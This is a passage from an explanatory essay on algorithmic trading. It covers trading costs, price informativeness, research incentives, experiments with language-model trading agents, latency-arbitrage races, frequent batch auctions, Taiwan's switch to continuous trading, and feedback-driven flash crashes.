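Average spreads can hide a lot of variation. Suppose programs keep the spread on a share at 2 cents on 249 of the year's 250 trading days but let it reach 50 cents on the remaining day, while human dealers would have charged 3 cents every day. The programs are 27% cheaper on average, but an investor who has to sell on the bad day pays almost 17 times what the dealers would have charged.

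Hendershott and colleagues acknowledged that stock markets were fairly calm during their 2003 experiment, and that market makers might switch off their machines if prices fell sharply. Later evidence partly supports this concern. In nearly all of the 42 markets that Boehmer and colleagues studied, algorithmic trading was linked to wider spreads on the days when it was most strongly linked to higher volatility. They also cite a study of Toronto in which high-frequency firms withdrew their quotes at the same time under difficult conditions. A review paper for the UK government, *Electronic trading and market structure*, concluded that trading costs had fallen but become more erratic.

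Korajczyk and Murphy cite contrary evidence from Allen Carrion, who found that high-frequency firms on Nasdaq tended to supply liquidity when it was scarce and take it when it was plentiful. His sample covered 2008 and 2009, which included some very turbulent months. Both findings could be true if these firms step in when spreads are a little wide but leave when they can no longer tell what a share is worth.

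None of these studies has data from after 2014, and repeating them today would be difficult. The autoquote study measured the effect of adding programs to a market where people still set many of the prices, and large stock markets no longer work that way. Spreads in the busiest assets also could not fall much further. In the five most closely studied funds in the microwave research, more than half of all quotes already had a spread of exactly one cent, the smallest the rules allowed. Further competition would have to affect the number of shares on offer or how long the offers last.

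In calm markets, the early savings for ordinary trades have probably lasted, because the slow, hand-typed quotes that made trading expensive haven't come back. There is much less reason to believe that each faster generation of programs has saved investors more money.

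## Have algorithms made prices more informative?

Algorithms have made prices react faster to news, but they have probably also reduced how much research prices reflect before companies report their earnings. A price can become more informative because traders act sooner on known facts, or because somebody discovers a new fact and trades on it. Most of the favourable evidence is about reactions to known facts over seconds, while most of the unfavourable evidence is about the discovery of new facts over weeks or years.

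### Known facts reach prices sooner

*High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) studied 26 high-frequency firms that traded 120 US stocks on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading volume in the largest stocks and 18% in the smallest.

The study uses a statistical model to split price movements into lasting changes and temporary errors. Suppose a share jumps from $20.00 to $20.06 when a large order arrives, then settles at $20.04. Four cents of the jump were lasting and two cents were an error. Someone who buys at $20.00 helps move the price to its new level, and someone who sells at $20.06 helps correct the error.

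On balance, the high-frequency firms did both. In large stocks, each $10,000 of their unexpected net buying was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points, or about 0.04 cents on a $20 share. On the most volatile tenth of trading days, the relationship was in the same direction and generally stronger.

The firms' market orders produced this result. Their limit orders tended to be on the losing side of lasting price changes because of adverse selection.

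The firms' market orders predicted price changes for only three to four seconds. The pricing errors they traded against were also brief. Roughly half of an error remained after one second, which implies about 5% after four seconds. The errors might have lasted longer without these firms, but the study has no data on a market without them.

The firms were partly predicting other investors' orders. Brogaard and colleagues cite Nicholas Hirschey, who used similar Nasdaq data and found that buying by high-frequency firms in one second predicted buying by other investors in the next. If those investors had done research, a program that bought just before them would seem to add information to the price, when it had only detected their buying early. Brogaard and colleagues found that detecting orders early doesn't explain all of the firms' ability to predict prices.

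Limit orders seem to have become more important since then. The abstract of a talk at Imperial College London, based on later work with Canadian data, attributes 60–80% of price discovery to high-frequency firms, mainly through their limit orders. This is a more benign way to move a price, because a market maker who raises both quotes after good news makes the price more accurate without buying from anyone at the old price.

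Currency markets provide a simpler example of programs correcting prices. If a euro costs $1.20 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 132 yen. If somebody offers 132.10 yen, a program can buy a million euros for dollars, sell them for yen and change the yen back into dollars, for a profit of about $909 before costs. In *Rise of the Machines* (2014), Alain Chaboud and three co-authors studied trading between the euro, dollar and yen from 2003 to 2007. They found that algorithmic trading made such opportunities rarer, mostly because programs traded against prices that were out of date. Algorithmic trading also made very short-term price changes less predictable.

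Company news now enters prices very quickly too, even after the exchanges have closed. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that an earnings announcement almost always makes the company's share price jump at once, and makes other companies' prices more likely to jump. The finding doesn't show how much of this speed is due to algorithms, but a person would struggle to read the report and trade before the price moved.

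Few decisions outside financial markets depend on a price being right three seconds sooner. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that, as in Hirshleifer's examples, the benefit to society may be small or even negative if the information would soon have become public anyway. They also point out that information doesn't get into prices by itself, so if these firms disappeared, others would have to do the same work. That is a good reason to have traders who correct prices, though it doesn't support as strongly the need for them to do it within seconds.

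### Less research before earnings reports

An earnings report is a useful test of how much investors discover for themselves, because a diligent researcher could have worked out part of the news in advance. Suppose a share rises by $4 from a month before the report to a few days after it. If $2.40 of that rise comes before the report, investors had already discovered 60% of the news.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) applied a measure of this kind to 54,879 stock-quarters (one US stock in one quarter), using SEC data that start in 2012. Prices contained 9–13% less information before announcements for each one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading. If prices would otherwise have contained 60% of the news, they would contain about 52–55%. The loss was detectable up to a month before the announcement.

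Programs may prefer companies that people research less, so Weller needed an instrument, as in the autoquote study, and used the share price. US share prices move in cents, so the smallest possible change is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, which affects how attractive the stock is to trading programs. The price level is otherwise fairly arbitrary, since a company can halve it by splitting each share in two. But many shares have low prices because the company is in trouble, and investors may research troubled companies differently.

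An SEC experiment provides better evidence. In October 2016 the regulator raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for a randomly chosen group of smaller companies. *Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) found that algorithmic trading in these companies fell on all four of its measures. Share returns before earnings announcements then predicted the earnings better, and more people visited the SEC's online archive of company filings. Volume and volatility around the announcements fell sharply, as expected if investors already knew more of the news.

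The visits to the archive suggest that people did more research, not only that prices moved earlier. Random selection also rules out that programs had avoided well-researched companies. But a five-cent step affects more than algorithmic trading, since it can also widen spreads and make market making more profitable. The experiment left out large companies, where algorithms are most active, so the effect there could differ.

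### How a program can make research unprofitable

Suppose a fund spends $100,000 on research and learns that a share is worth $2 more than its current price. It buys 200,000 shares and pays an average of 50 cents above the starting price because its own orders push the price up. It makes $300,000 on the shares, or $200,000 after paying for the research.

If programs notice the first few orders and buy alongside the fund, the price rises faster, and the fund pays an average of $1.60 above the starting price. Its profit on the shares is $80,000, less than the research cost. A fund that expects this won't do the research, and the share will stay $2 too cheap until the company publishes its results.

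Trading programs don't need to know anything about a company. They make its price more accurate when somebody has researched it, but they can also reduce how often anybody does that research, which must pay for itself, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued. A study of the programs' trades will show only the benefit, because the data don't include the orders that funds would have placed if they had done the research.

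*High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2019) describes formal models in which algorithmic trading can reduce research. In a model by Liyan Yang and Haoxiang Zhu, an informed trader adds random orders to hide from a "back-runner" who learns from past trades. The random orders make prices less informative, and the informed trader also does less research. In another model, by Markus Baldauf and Joshua Mollner, faster high-frequency firms reduce both research and the spread. Narrower spreads could therefore partly reflect a loss of research.

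The effect probably depends on the type of algorithm. NBER's *Market Microstructure* (2015), a conference programme from the US research organisation, includes a summary of a 2015 draft by Weller. According to the summary, information losses were concentrated in stocks where algorithms often took other traders' quotes relative to how much they posted their own. This fits the Canadian evidence on trading costs, in which the most successful institutions benefited most when high-frequency firms cut back.

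Companies can make up for some of the lost research. Stephan (2024), in *The Effect of Algorithmic Trading on Management Guidance*, found that managers gave more and better forecasts with their earnings announcements when algorithms were more active in their company's shares. The forecasts seem to have reduced the gap between what different investors knew. But managers can only publish what they know, and share prices are useful partly because managers can learn from them. For instance, investors may have noticed that a competitor's product is selling better than the company expected.

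In *The Real Effects of Algorithmic Trading*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Yan (2019) found that managers learned less from share prices and invested less efficiently where algorithmic trading was heavier. Financial analysts also learned less from prices when they revised their forecasts. If these findings hold up, the loss of information affects companies and analysts as well as the traders who compete for profits.

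Less research isn't always bad, though. In the model in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025), traders spend too much on private information as it becomes cheaper, and trade on it too heavily. Some of the research that algorithms discourage may therefore have been worth more to the fund doing it than to anyone else. Weller's measure can't distinguish this research from research that would have led a company to build a better factory or cancel a bad one.

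### Prices and profits several years later

The best-known long-run study is more favourable. In *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (2016), Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov measured how well share prices predicted the later earnings of large US companies. They found that prices had become better predictors since 1960, especially of earnings three to five years ahead, which is far enough ahead to matter for investment in factories or research.

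This is weak evidence about the effect of algorithms. Over those decades professional funds grew, computers became cheap and companies published more data, any of which could have made prices more informative. The companies in the sample also changed. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (2022), a reply by Maryam Farboodi and colleagues, found that the improvement was concentrated in large, fast-growing companies, and that the prices of other companies hadn't become more informative in the same way.

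Gider and colleagues used Bai, Philippon and Savov's measure to study high-frequency trading. They compared 18 stock markets before and after such trading began, which was as early as 2003 in the United States and Germany and as late as 2009 in India. For comparison, they used five Asian markets where taxes, fees or trading rules had kept high-frequency firms out.

After high-frequency trading began, prices became worse at predicting companies' cash flows and investment. The decline for cash flows two or more years ahead was at least 48% of a standard deviation, and for those five years ahead it was about 88%. Mutual funds' holdings also moved closer to the market as a whole, as one would expect if funds were doing less research on individual companies.

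There are good reasons to be careful with these large effects. The start dates are estimates based on when trades became smaller or cancelled orders more common. Countries that adopted high-frequency trading early may also have differed in unmeasured ways. But some other cause is less likely because the decline was greater in large companies, where high-frequency firms trade most, and the growth of exchange-traded funds didn't explain it.

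The two long-run findings can both be true. US prices may have become more informative over fifty years because of better data and more professional investors, while high-frequency trading held back some of the improvement. Neither study measures the newest programs, whose main advantage is better analysis rather than speed.

### Better analysis of public data, fewer private discoveries

In Shimao's model, prices can come to reveal fewer new facts even as trading programs get better at analysing company reports. This is unexpected, because better analysis should produce more accurate forecasts, and trading on those forecasts should make prices more informative.

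In the model, investors combine a forecast from public data with a private clue, such as a supplier's remark about strong orders. Suppose an investor predicts from public data that a share will pay $10, and the part of the payoff that research could still explain has a variance of 4. The clue's error also has a variance of 4, so the investor gives the clue a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. If the clue points to $11, the forecast rises by 50 cents.

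If a better program reduces the first variance to 1, the clue's weight falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The same clue then raises the forecast by only 20 cents, so the investor has less reason to trade on it.

There is also an effect in the opposite direction, because a more confident investor takes larger positions. In Shimao's formula, the number of shares the investor buys in response to the clue is proportional to

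weight of the clue ÷ remaining variance of the payoff

If events that no research could predict add another 1 to the variance, the total remaining variance falls from 3 to 1.8, so the response to the clue falls from 0.5/3 to 0.2/1.8. An investor who would have bought 167 shares because of the clue now buys 111. This example leaves out what investors learn from the price itself. Without the unpredictable events, the two effects would cancel out exactly.

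When investors trade less on private clues, random buying and selling hides more of the information in those clues. In Shimao's main numerical example, 55% of the investors get a program that can also use three earlier rounds of public data. Their response to private clues falls by about 21%. The precision of prices about private information falls by less, about 8%, because the other investors have much better clues.

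The loss then grows to 16% as all investors retrain their programs on the new prices. Much of the extra loss can come from investors who never bought the better program, because their old programs now learn from a market that the better ones have changed.

At the same time, prices become more useful to people with limited tools. The model has two observers who see the current share price and want to estimate the economic condition behind the asset's payoff. Besides the price, one can use only the latest economic indicators, while the other can also analyse earlier public data.

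| Observer | Uncertainty removed by seeing the price, before | After the better program spreads | Change in information from the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited tools | 51% | 62% | +36% |
| Advanced tools | 30% | 27% | −13% |

(The first two columns convert Shimao's information measure into the percentage fall in variance, so the last column isn't the percentage difference between them.)

Whether prices have become more informative depends on who is looking at them. The limited observer learns more from the price because it now contains some of the advanced program's analysis. The advanced observer could already do that analysis, so they learn only what the price adds to it, which is less than before because investors trade less on their private clues.

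These percentages come from one hypothetical market and aren't estimates for any real exchange. Shimao proves that both effects can occur together in a competitive market, at least when only a few investors have upgraded. The initial fall in trading on private clues also depends on assumptions, including that the clues are about what determines the payoff. Better programs could have a different effect if they mainly reduce other risks.

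Shimao also simulated markets in which neural networks learned to forecast and trade. As the better networks spread, seeing the price improved the limited observer's forecast by 12.4% more than before, and the advanced observer's by 6.8% less. The benefit of upgrading to the better network fell by 44%. So the pattern doesn't depend on investors having perfect forecasting formulas, but the results come from only three training runs per setting, and the networks kept changing when they trained on new data.

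Shimao's earnings test, described earlier, uses real prices, with 58,807 quarterly observations from 2018 to 2025. Recent market data improved the simple model's forecasts more than the richer model's, whose gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains is more reliable. As expected, the simple model gained more in seven of the eight years. The market data closed about 15.5% of the gap in accuracy between the models.

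Shimao then checked how share prices reacted to 55,740 earnings announcements. Prices reacted much less to the part of the earnings surprise that only the richer model had predicted than to the part it had missed. Investors may already have worked out the predictable part, or may have thought it mattered less for the company's value. Share prices did not detectably drift in the predicted direction in the weeks before the announcement, so there is no direct sign that the information entered prices then.

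This evidence from real markets supports the claim that you learn less from a price if you have already analysed the public data well. It can't show that AI has reduced price discovery, because Shimao had no data on which investors used AI or what private information they had.

In a small experiment, Shimao gave two language models the same financial data on 50 company-quarters, plus an invented private estimate of coming earnings. When both models also had past market returns, the newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. The models made forecasts but didn't trade.

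### Can AI agents combine what they know?

Even if each agent has a useful clue, trading still has to combine the clues in the price. Suppose a security pays $1 only if a factory opens and the government approves its product, and each event independently has a 50% chance. The starting price is 25 cents. An agent who knows the factory will open buys until the price reaches 50 cents. A second agent, who knows the product will be approved, sees the price rise, infers that the factory will open and buys until the price reaches $1. The price now reflects both facts, although the agents never communicated directly.

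*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can combine their private information into a market price by trading. Each market had three agents, whose private signals together determined the correct answer. An automated market maker always offered a price, so agents never had to wait for someone to trade with. This makes poor results easier to attribute to the agents' reasoning, but it also makes the task easier than trading on an exchange.

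In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty, using eight models, mostly small or inexpensive. In the easiest markets, each agent had to work out only one other agent's signal. The hardest were a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see everyone's face except their own and must work out whether theirs is dirty by watching what others do or don't do.

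In the two easier types of market, the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100%. This fell to 73% in the hard markets and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than chance. People struggle at a similar point. In most experiments, they manage no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know. Some markets did much worse than the median, with the agents becoming almost certain of the wrong answer.

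Letting the agents post public messages didn't help, and neither did longer trading or instructions to think strategically. In theory, rational traders should have found the right price under all of these conditions. Galanis ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first received a summary of what had and hadn't worked before, and those agents did no better.

The agents also planned poorly. Even when they knew the market would last nine rounds, they revealed more of their private information in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds in different versions of the game. They seemed to treat rounds 3 and 6 as endings too.

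More capable teams did better, mainly because prices in fewer of their markets came to strongly favor the wrong answer. The typical market didn't reliably improve with the team's capability. An agent earned more if it was more capable, but less if the other agents were more capable.

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models. These models combined information more often in the three easier types of market but not in the hardest. Stronger models have come out since and may do better in the hardest type. The experiments also leave out problems that real traders face, such as false rumours and learning agents whose collusion keeps information out of prices.

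The April models did improve on the hardest markets in one way. When they failed, the price usually stayed near 50 cents, whereas the weaker models had often pushed the price of the wrong answer close to $1. A price of 50 cents contains no useful information, but anyone relying on it can at least see that trading hasn't revealed the answer.

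## Is the race for speed worth its cost?

The race for speed is probably not worth its cost, at least for the last few millionths of a second. In London in 2015, races between fast firms added about half a basis point to the cost of other people's trades, or roughly 50 pence on £10,000. Hardly anyone outside those firms seems to gain when a price changes a few microseconds sooner. But the harm is too small for most households to notice, and the best-known remedy hasn't had a proper test.

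The firms are racing for latency arbitrage, which is profiting from a quote that public news has made out of date before its owner can change it. Suppose share index futures jump in Chicago. Funds that hold the same shares are now worth more, and every firm with a fast data feed can see this, but for an instant offers to sell the funds at the old price remain in the order books. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that market design causes the problem. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so one firm always comes first, even when they all learn the news together.

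### A spread without private information

Suppose five equally fast firms trade the same stock. One, the market maker, posts quotes, and the other four wait for news. When the price jumps, the market maker sends a message to cancel its old quote, and the others send orders to trade against it, which traders call sniping. Each of the five messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker is sniped four times out of five.

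Say that 10 investors arrive each minute to buy or sell one share, and that once a minute public news moves the price by 5 pence. If the half-spread is h, each investor pays the market maker h, and a successful sniper gains 5 − h. The average earnings per minute are then

market maker: 10h − (4/5)(5 − h)

each sniper: (1/5)(5 − h)

Any of these firms can do either job, so both must pay equally well. Setting the two lines equal gives 10h = 5 − h, and h is about 0.45 pence. In general:

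investor arrival rate × half-spread = jump rate × expected gain from a jump beyond the half-spread

The full spread is therefore about 0.9 pence although nobody has private information. In Glosten and Milgrom's model it would be zero. The number of firms does not affect the spread, because with more rivals the market maker loses more races but each sniper wins fewer.

Sniping also makes it expensive to offer large amounts. Suppose only two of the 10 investors want a second share. Snipers will take the second share as often as the first, so the market maker has to recover the same losses from fewer customers. The condition becomes 2h = 5 − h, so the half-spread on the second share is 1.67 pence.

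### Why firms spend too much

In this example, the races are worth 4.5 pence a minute in total, the same amount investors pay in half-spreads. Each of the five firms earns 0.9 pence a minute before paying for its equipment.

Now one firm buys a faster connection. It wins every race and collects the whole 4.5 pence until the others buy the same connection. Each firm then wins one race in five again and earns what it did before, minus the cost of the new equipment. Investors pay the same spread because speed doesn't appear in the equation. The next improvement starts the process again. If new firms can enter freely, the firms together eventually spend the entire prize on speed.

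Aldridge describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has a reason to invest in speed regardless of what its rivals do, though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

The argument applies only to some gains in speed. Replacing clerks with computers clearly made trading cheaper, but most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Since then, traders have gone from competing over milliseconds to competing over microseconds and even nanoseconds. As in Hirshleifer's examples, knowing something slightly earlier than others can be profitable without being useful. Trading even became cheaper when rain interrupted the microwave links to Chicago.

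### Counting the losers

Budish and colleagues estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year. Estimating the total is harder because ordinary market data don't show who lost a race. The order book doesn't record orders or cancellations that arrive too late.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the messages that the London Stock Exchange sent and received, including the error messages to firms whose requests arrived too late. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to get them. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages on the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized UK companies, over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

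The study counts a race when at least two participants try to trade against or cancel orders in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book, and some succeed while others fail. They must also act at "the same time", which in the main analysis means that the second participant acted too soon after the first to be responding to the first one's message. The maximum gap allowed averaged about 200 microseconds.

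| | 100 largest companies | Next 250 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Portion of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average profit per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |
| Average cost of trading (effective spread) | 3.27 basis points | 8.06 basis points |
| Estimated saving without latency arbitrage | 20% | 12% |

There was about one race a minute in each of the largest companies' shares. The most common gap between the first winner and the first loser was 5–10 microseconds, and the average was 79 microseconds. All the races in a typical large company's shares took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first but took slightly longer to get through the exchange's computers.

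These clusters of messages were very unlikely to be coincidences. If messages had arrived at random, even two relevant ones would have come within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but provided only 42% of them. Four of the six specialised in sniping, taking five times as much in races as they provided. The typical victim was a slower firm, whereas the market maker in the example above is as fast as everybody else. Slower firms tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races where their quotes were at stake, compared with 35% for the top six.

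Even the fastest firms lost an average of 1.7 basis points when others raced for their quotes, and slower firms lost 1.9. Outside races, supplying quotes was slightly profitable for both groups.

In about 12% of races, the best price had just changed in a way that suggests fast firms were competing to accept an unusually attractive order from an investor's execution algorithm, rather than reacting to news.

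The profit per race is small, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But with 71,000 races a day, total profits averaged £132,000 a day. This amounts to a "tax" of 0.53 basis points on the value of trading outside races, or 0.42 basis points on the value of all trading.

Trading outside races cost about 3.2 basis points, and 0.53 basis points is 17% of that. The estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make trading 17% cheaper comes from this calculation. It assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors.

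The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the same time. The saving falls to 7% with a 50-microsecond window and rises to 42% with a 3-millisecond window. The main definition is sensible because it leaves out firms that were only reacting to the first trade. But it also leaves out slower firms responding to the same news, so the true figure could easily be higher.

### From London to the world

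Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage in UK shares was worth about £60 million a year, or 0.42 basis points of the value traded. They apply the same rate to the value of share trading on the world's exchanges in 2018, which gives $4.8 billion.

This second figure needs more caution than the first. About $2.8 billion of it comes from three US exchange groups, so more than half of the total depends on American markets behaving like London's. US shares trade on many more venues, which creates more opportunities to find an outdated price, so the American figure could well be too low. Another $600 million comes from Shanghai and Shenzhen, where investors generally can't sell shares on the day they buy them, which makes this kind of arbitrage much harder.

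The published range of $2.3–8.4 billion comes from changing the definition of a race in the London data, so it doesn't cover these differences between countries. The total also leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and trading away from exchanges. The evidence supports an estimate of billions of dollars a year, but only weakly supports the specific figure of $5 billion.

Not all of this money is wasted. Firms' spending on radio towers, special chips and engineers is a cost to society, because those resources could be used for something else, but any profit they keep is a transfer from investors. Some of the prize is probably profit, since only six firms win most races, but the study has no data on what the firms spent.

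The measurements are also more than eleven years old. Faster equipment alone shouldn't have reduced the prize, according to the model, but changes in where and how people trade might have. Repeating the study requires records of the failed messages, and Aquilina and colleagues believed in 2021 that most regulators didn't collect them.

### Auctions ten times a second

Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval and then match them all at a single price, so arriving first within the interval would bring no advantage.

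This protects a market maker in two ways. First, if snipers are 100 microseconds faster, the market maker can still cancel in time unless the news arrives in one particular 100-microsecond stretch of the interval, which would happen with about 0.1% of news. Second, if an old offer at £10.00 remains when the share is worth £10.05, the snipers have to outbid one another for it. The auction price rises to about £10.05, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

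Customers with private information would still cause losses. Suppose the earlier example also had a 5-pence jump every two minutes that only one trader knew about. The half-spread would be 0.65 pence with continuous trading and 0.24 pence in an auction market, where only the private jumps matter.

Other models are less favourable to auctions. In the theoretical paper *Discrete or continuous trading?*, high-frequency firms sometimes can't process news before an auction, so better-informed rivals trade against their outdated quotes. Auctions can then make trading more expensive, unless they are very frequent or very infrequent.

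The most common objection is that auctions delay prices. Aldridge cites a 2017 model by Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu of how often a market should trade to best get shares to the people who value them most. If news arrives on a schedule, the market should trade as often as news arrives. If it arrives at random, the market should trade far more often, because otherwise traders have to wait to respond.

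This seems to be mainly an argument against slow auctions, though Aldridge treats it as one against replacing continuous trading. If important news arrives once a minute, an auction every tenth of a second gives traders 600 opportunities to respond to each item. An urgent order would wait a twentieth of a second on average, which hardly matters to a pension fund that trades all day.

European exchanges already run periodic auctions, but they provide little evidence about the proposal. According to Aldridge, ESMA found in 2019 that 99.9% of the orders sent to these auctions used a reference price set elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Such auctions can be useful to investors, but they can't show what would happen without a continuous market because they depend on one for their prices.

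### Taiwan changes in the other direction

The best real-world evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The other 19 of the world's 20 largest stock markets already traded continuously, according to Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022).

Taiwan's switch to continuous trading came at a bad time for researchers. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the pandemic sell-off had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks. The exchange also introduced market orders and other new order types on the day continuous trading began, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

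*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar companies in South Korea, where the pandemic had followed a similar course. It compares November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020 to avoid the worst of the panic. The figures below are for a purchase and a later sale together.

| Measure | Average before the switch | Estimated change |
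|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 basis points | +36% |
| Realised spread | 17.73 basis points | −11% |
| Effective spread | 22.38 basis points | +5% |

Price impact, the measure of adverse selection, rose sharply, as Budish and colleagues' model predicts. Market makers' remaining revenue fell, perhaps because they could now sell unwanted shares at any moment or because more firms were competing. If ending continuous trading raised this part of investors' costs, they would save less than the 17% estimated for London.

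The three changes don't add up, however. Price impact rose by 1.7 basis points and the realised spread fell by 1.9, which implies that the effective spread fell by 0.2, making trading slightly cheaper, but the study estimates that it rose by 1.1. The mismatch probably comes from how the study rescales each measure before estimating the change. The rise in adverse selection is large whichever months the researchers use, but the small rise in total cost is much less certain.

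It is also unclear how much of that rise came from latency arbitrage, because Indriawan and colleagues had no data on failed messages. Taiwan taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market makers. The average race in London earned less than two basis points, so few such races would have been worth winning in Taiwan. Some of the extra adverse selection may have come instead from traders with better information or analysis.

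The Taiwan study mentioned earlier (Lee and co-authors, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies. According to Aldridge, those companies' shares also earned unusually high returns, as one would expect if investors valued the improvement, and faster traders captured more of the gains.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly cover different companies. Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the 100 largest, and even there, trading costs didn't rise for the least-traded third. Costs plausibly fell for still smaller companies. News and related prices change less often for these companies, so traders have less to race over, while the freedom to trade at any moment may help market makers more. The studies also agree that continuous trading did little to make large companies'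 prices more efficient. Lee and co-authors found a marginal effect, and Indriawan and colleagues found an improvement in only one of four main measures.

Citadel Securities judged the switch much more favourably. Its analysis in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* reports narrower spreads, steadier prices and better price discovery. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest electronic market makers and the federation represents exchanges, so both have a financial interest in the answer. For the largest companies, the comparison with Korea is more convincing. It showed quoted spreads widening by 13% and volatility rising by 5%.

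None of this directly tests the auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, which would last a tenth of a second. Taiwan's lasted five seconds, 50 times as long, and an order waited 2.5 seconds on average. Overall market quality had improved when the exchange shortened its auctions from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, according to a study that Aldridge cites. Taiwan does provide reasonable evidence that auctions lasting several seconds are too slow for smaller companies.

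### Speed bumps

A smaller change is to keep continuous trading but delay some messages. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. If a sniper's order and a market maker's cancellation wait equally long, the faster firm still wins. But the delay protects orders whose prices the exchange itself adjusts, because the exchange can update them while the sniper's order waits.

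Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would take an existing quote. In the five-firm example, the market maker could then cancel before any sniper arrived, and public news would no longer widen the spread. But the market maker could also use the delay to cancel for other reasons. If a fund bought shares on one exchange, a program could withdraw its offers on a second exchange while the rest of the fund's order was delayed there. The spread would look narrow, but the fund might not be able to trade at the displayed price. Batch auctions have less of this problem because nobody gets extra time to cancel.

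### Exchanges profit from the race

Exchanges have good reasons not to offer auctions, even if auctions would save investors money and might attract rivals' customers. A summary of a talk by Budish, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, says that modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not from trading fees. They sell fast data feeds and space for traders' machines beside their own, and firms would pay much less for these if being first no longer mattered.

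Indriawan and colleagues emphasize trading fees more. In Taiwan, trading volume rose by about 6% after the switch, which they attribute to latency arbitrage, so an exchange could earn more even if some ordinary investors traded less. The two accounts differ on where most of the money comes from, but in both, an exchange that ended the race would lose revenue.

By 2021 only one US exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to run periodic auctions in shares, and it planned to run them beside the continuous market on one of its smaller exchanges. Adding auctions is easier than replacing the continuous market, but it leaves the quotes in that market as exposed to sniping as before.

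## Do algorithms cause flash crashes?

Algorithms can make a crash faster and deeper, but they have rarely caused one alone. A flash crash is a sudden, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-documented case began with heavy selling when traders were nervous. Programs then sold more because volume was rising or their holdings had become too large, while many traders stopped buying. Nobody has shown that flash crashes happen more often now than before trading was automated.

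### How selling leads to more selling

Suppose a group of funds worth $100 billion is meant never to fall below $80 billion. A formula lets the funds hold shares worth three times the $20 billion cushion above that floor, or $60 billion, with the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 1%, the funds lose $0.6 billion and the cushion shrinks to $19.4 billion. The formula now allows only $58.2 billion of shares, but the funds still hold $59.4 billion, so they sell $1.2 billion.

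These sales lower the price again, which leads to more sales. If selling $1 billion lowers the price by 0.25%, then the funds' response to a 1% fall causes another fall of 0.3%, which causes another of about 0.09%, and so on. If each fall causes another that is a fraction f of its size, the falls add up to

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − f)

With f = 0.3, a 1% fall becomes 1.43%, which is hardly a crash.

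But f also depends on the market makers who buy what the funds sell. As they approach their maximum holdings, they lower their prices, offer to buy less or switch off their programs. If selling $1 billion now lowers the price by 0.75%, f rises to 0.9 and the same 1% fall grows to 10%. If f reaches 1, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or trading stops. A selling rule can therefore seem harmless for years and then cause a crash when market makers have little room to buy more.

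Arbitrage spreads the fall to other markets. Programs that buy cheap futures and sell the underlying shares add buyers to the futures market but pass the selling on to the stock market.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The funds in this example use a form of portfolio insurance, the strategy behind much of the selling in October 1987. The Dow Jones index fell 32% between 14 and 20 October, including 23% on Monday the 19th. The feedback loop was similar, even though people still handled many of the orders, but this wasn't a flash crash because prices took well over a year to recover.

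The official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), concluded that an initial fall had set off mechanical selling, regardless of price, by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. By the Friday before the crash, the insurers' formulas had called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more selling was coming, so they had a good reason to sell first.

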